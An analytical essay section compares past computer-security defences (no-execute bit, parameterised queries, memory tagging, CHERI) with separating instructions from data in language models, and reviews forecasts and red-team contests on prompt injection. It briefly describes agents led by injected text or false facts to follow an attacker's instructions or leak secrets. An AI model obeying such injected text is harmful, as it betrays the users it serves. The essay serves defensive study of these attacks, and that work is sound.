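Earlier security changes in computing are one of the few guides to how long it might take to separate instructions from data in language models, since no law sets a deadline. Those defences took from about a year to more than a decade to come into general use after they became usable, and the overhead of running them explains little of that variation. Published forecasts help less because they are about whether anyone will solve prompt injection, not whether labs will train a different kind of model.

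### The no-execute bit

A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the space it has set aside, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can use this to plant machine code and make the processor run it. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to this attack and trace the first warning about buffer overflows to 1972.

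The no-execute bit marks a page of memory as data. The processor stops any program that tries to run an instruction from that page. Some mainframes of the 1960s could do something similar, but ordinary PCs could not do it page by page until AMD added the bit in 2003. The check takes almost no extra time, because the processor looks up each page's permissions anyway.

Operating systems widely supported the no-execute bit by 2004. Microsoft added support to Windows XP that August, a year after the Blaster worm had spread through a buffer overflow. On home PCs, the protection covered only Windows' own components by default, because some existing programs generate code as they run and would have crashed.

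Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. They inserted only data, such as a false return address, that made the program's own instructions cause harm. The invented refund policy in the marketplace disputes works in much the same way, because the agent follows its legitimate instructions but relies on a false fact.

### Parameterised queries

Parameterised queries, also called prepared statements, are the fix for SQL injection. Java's standard database interface included them in 1997, before most people had heard of the problem. According to David C, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and they are now rare.

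A parameterised query is about as fast as an ordinary one, and sometimes faster because the database can reuse its plan for carrying it out, so speed can't explain this delay. But database companies couldn't rewrite their customers' queries for them. Each website's developers had to do it themselves, and the unsafe queries worked well until someone attacked them. David C credits a decade of breaches with producing better defaults.

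Source labels could be delayed in the same way if the developers of every application had to add them by hand, which is a good reason for labs to set safe defaults.

### Memory tagging in phones

Memory tagging catches memory errors that the no-execute bit misses. In Arm's design, each 16-byte block of memory has a tag from 0 to 15, and so does each pointer, the address a program uses to reach something in memory. Suppose a messaging app stores an incoming photo in memory tagged 3, next to the user's contacts in memory tagged 9. If a malformed photo runs past the end of its space, the app tries to write to the contacts using a pointer tagged 3, and the processor stops the app because the tags don't match.

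Each 4-bit tag covers 128 bits of memory, an overhead of about 3 percent. An attacker who guesses a tag at random has a one-in-sixteen chance of being right.

Google began working with Arm on the Memory Tagging Extension in 2018 (Google, 2023), and Arm published the specification in 2019. In October 2023, Google's Pixel 8 became the first production phone to offer it, as an option for developers. Brand (2023), a security researcher at Google, turned it on for nearly everything on his own phone and noticed no slowdown, but that is one person's impression. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* advises against the developer setting for normal use because it might make a phone slower or less stable.

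Apple was the first to turn on memory tagging for everyone, in the iPhone 17 in 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes five years of work. The company found the 2019 specification too weak to use as a defence because one of its modes reported errors late, which gave attackers time to act, and because the processor did not check access to untagged memory. Apple and Arm published a stronger version in 2022. Apple's own staff attacked the system from 2020 to 2025, and by the end they could not rebuild any of the known attack chains they tested.

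Apple's feature uses chip area and memory and slows the processor. Apple calls the slowdown minimal but gives no percentage. It says it built the feature to defend against mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and targets a small number of people. Most customers would never have noticed the difference, so Apple was presumably also protecting its reputation for security.

### Two designs that worked but did not spread

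Google had the same technology two years before the iPhone 17 but never turned it on for most users. According to Apple, Google offered it to people who joined a programme for users at high risk. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, turned on tagging across its whole system within weeks of the Pixel 8's launch, so it was practical on that phone.

GrapheneOS reported in August 2026 that the Pixel 11, unlike earlier Pixels, had no usable memory tagging. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS then found minimal support in the hardware, which Google had disabled in the firmware. GrapheneOS thinks Google removed the circuits that made tagging fast in order to save money. Google had given it no explanation, according to CyberInsider, and an undisclosed hardware flaw is also possible. Notebookcheck's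 *Leaked documents show Google planned and then cut a key Pixel 11* supports the view that the removal was deliberate. In early September GrapheneOS was still testing whether the remaining support was fast enough to use, according to Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (2026).

If labs offer attention gates as a setting and few customers turn them on, the labs will have little reason to keep paying for them.

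Researchers at Cambridge University and SRI International began CHERI, a more ambitious design, in 2010. It stores limits inside each pointer, such as where the program may read and whether it may write. A hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine, and ordinary instructions cannot forge that bit, much as an email cannot change its own source label. Arm built a prototype called Morello with British government support and released it to researchers in 2022.

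CHERI doubles the memory each pointer takes, from 64 bits to 128. On Morello, the measured slowdown ranged from almost nothing to tens of percent, depending on the program. Developers must also recompile their software and change some of it, and chipmakers have little reason to sell processors for software that does not exist yet. A few companies have developed small CHERI chips for embedded devices, but no major phone or PC appears to use CHERI.

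### What the delays had in common

The table counts from the first version that product makers could have used, since the underlying flaws were often known much earlier:

| Change | Usable design | General use | Delay | Overhead | Effect on existing software | Could one supplier act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-execute bit in PCs | 2003 | From 2004 | About 1 year | Almost none | Some programs crashed | No, but a chipmaker and Microsoft were enough |
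| Parameterised queries | 1997 or earlier | After 2010 | At least 13 years | None | Developers had to rewrite queries | No |
| Memory tagging, iPhone | 2019 | 2025 | 6 years | Chip area and about 3% of tagged memory | Little change | Yes |
| Memory tagging, Pixel | 2019 | Optional from 2023 | Over 7 years so far | Similar memory use, unclear slowdown | Some apps might crash | Yes |
| CHERI | About 2014 | None yet | Over 12 years so far | Pointers twice as large, variable slowdown | Recompiling and some changes | No |

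Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the table omits defences that failed early and were forgotten. In these cases, overhead was a poor guide to the delay. Parameterised queries added no runtime overhead and took at least 13 years, while Apple's change used part of a chip and took six. The changes that depended on thousands of developers took longest. The Pixel and iPhone rows show that even a company that controls the whole product has to want the change. Insurers pushed companies to adopt multi-factor authentication, but not any of the changes in the table.

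A leading lab is in a similar position to Apple because it trains the model, usually runs it on servers it controls, and can set the default labels. Its main obstacle to adopting the cheaper retrofits is therefore likely to be doubt about the benefit or worry about lost capability, more than a need to coordinate with others.

### Where the comparison fails

A processor will not run any instruction from a memory page that carries the no-execute bit, so engineers could know what the bit would block before anyone attacked it. A source label is just as exact when it enters a language model, but in most designs training determines what the model does with it, so a lab has to find out by testing what the label will block. A hard attention mask has an exact effect, as the no-execute bit does, but it also blocks useful text.

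Failures are also easier to see in a processor. When tags don't match, the app crashes and the phone can record where the error occurred. One of Brand's colleagues found a bug in an app this way within weeks. If Maria's assistant ignores a source label and follows Tom's instructions, nothing crashes, and the reply looks like any other.

Models also change much faster than processors. Apple releases new iPhones every year, so its six-year wait covered about six generations. A lab that releases three models a year would go through six generations in two years. But Wu and colleagues published their source-marking method, ISE, in 2024, and two years later no lab has announced a model that uses it. Either counting generations is too optimistic, or ISE was never good enough to count as usable. The second explanation fits the evidence, since ISE barely reduced attacks when another group repeated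 the test.

A lab has months between models and must test the protection again each time, because further training can change how a model uses its labels. Apple could attack its design for five years before selling it, and the no-execute bit works the same way in every new processor. Automated attackers can shorten a lab's testing, but the lab would still have to repeat it for each model.

### Forecasts with dates and numbers

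In November 2024, Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers to put probabilities on about 30 questions. One became a market on the forecasting site Manifold, where people bet play money: *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*. It asks when a leading open model will resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection about as reliably as software such as Linux or Chrome resists attack today. In September 2025 the odds were:

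| Deadline (January 1) | Probability | Implied chance for the preceding year, if it had not happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% | – |
| 2027 | 51% | 37% |
| 2028 | 57% | 12% |
| 2029 | 76% | 44% |
| 2030 | 83% | 29% |

The odds in the last column vary for no obvious reason, which suggests that a few bets set them. The early forecasts also look too high. Even with SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, failed 8.8 percent of the adaptive tests on AgentDojo. That is far short of the market's standard, and the January 2027 deadline is less than a month away.

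For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers at a machine learning conference for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. Twelve expected coding agents to write malicious code, and eleven expected stolen data. Jagielski remembered only one who mentioned defences, and took this as an unspoken prediction that nobody would solve the problem in 2025, which proved correct. One participant, Yiming Zhang, guessed that damages would stay below $10 million by the end of the year, and no published loss contradicts this. Another, Javier Rando, expected attackers to find easier and more profitable methods, which fits the Binance theft a year later.

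### What agencies, labs and security experts expect

Most other predictions have no probability or deadline. The 2023 wording in the next table comes from Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). OpenAI made its statement in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) covers the conference where Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, spoke.

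| Date | Source | Statement | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Might be the "SQL injection of the future" | In 2025 the centre warned that it may be worse |
| December 2025 | David C, for the same centre | "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be | No complete fix a year later |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | Injections still worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 |
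| June 2026 | Ariel Fogel | Defenders must rely on containment until models and runtimes enforce firm privilege separation | No announced frontier model does so |
| July 2026 | Schneier | Prevention is "impossible in the general case" but improving in specific cases | Fable 5.1 resisted fixed attacks better, but not an attacker who had practised |

A year is too short to test a prediction of "never", and none of these statements rules out large improvements. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection "for years to come" and compares it to online scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate.

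Two public contests in 2026 show why people can disagree about progress. In the first, described by Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract secrets by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05 percent. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on the second contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

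No published forecast appears to address whether labs will adopt a separated architecture. Fogel's statement comes closest, but it makes separation a condition and gives no date. Pant and colleagues expect a mature defence to need separate channels for instructions and data, and call this a long-term engineering programme. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that other architectures seem possible, but did not predict that anyone would build one.

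Forecasts of whether attacks will be stopped completely are a poor guide to whether labs will change the architecture. A lab could add attention gates because they halve the number of successful attacks, even if it never expects to stop them all. It could also nearly solve the problem through training and strict permissions, without changing the architecture. A more useful forecasting question would be whether a leading lab will announce, by a given date, a model that receives source labels through a channel outside the text. Forecasters could resolve it from the lab's own documentation, although a lab that used such labels without saying so would count as a no.
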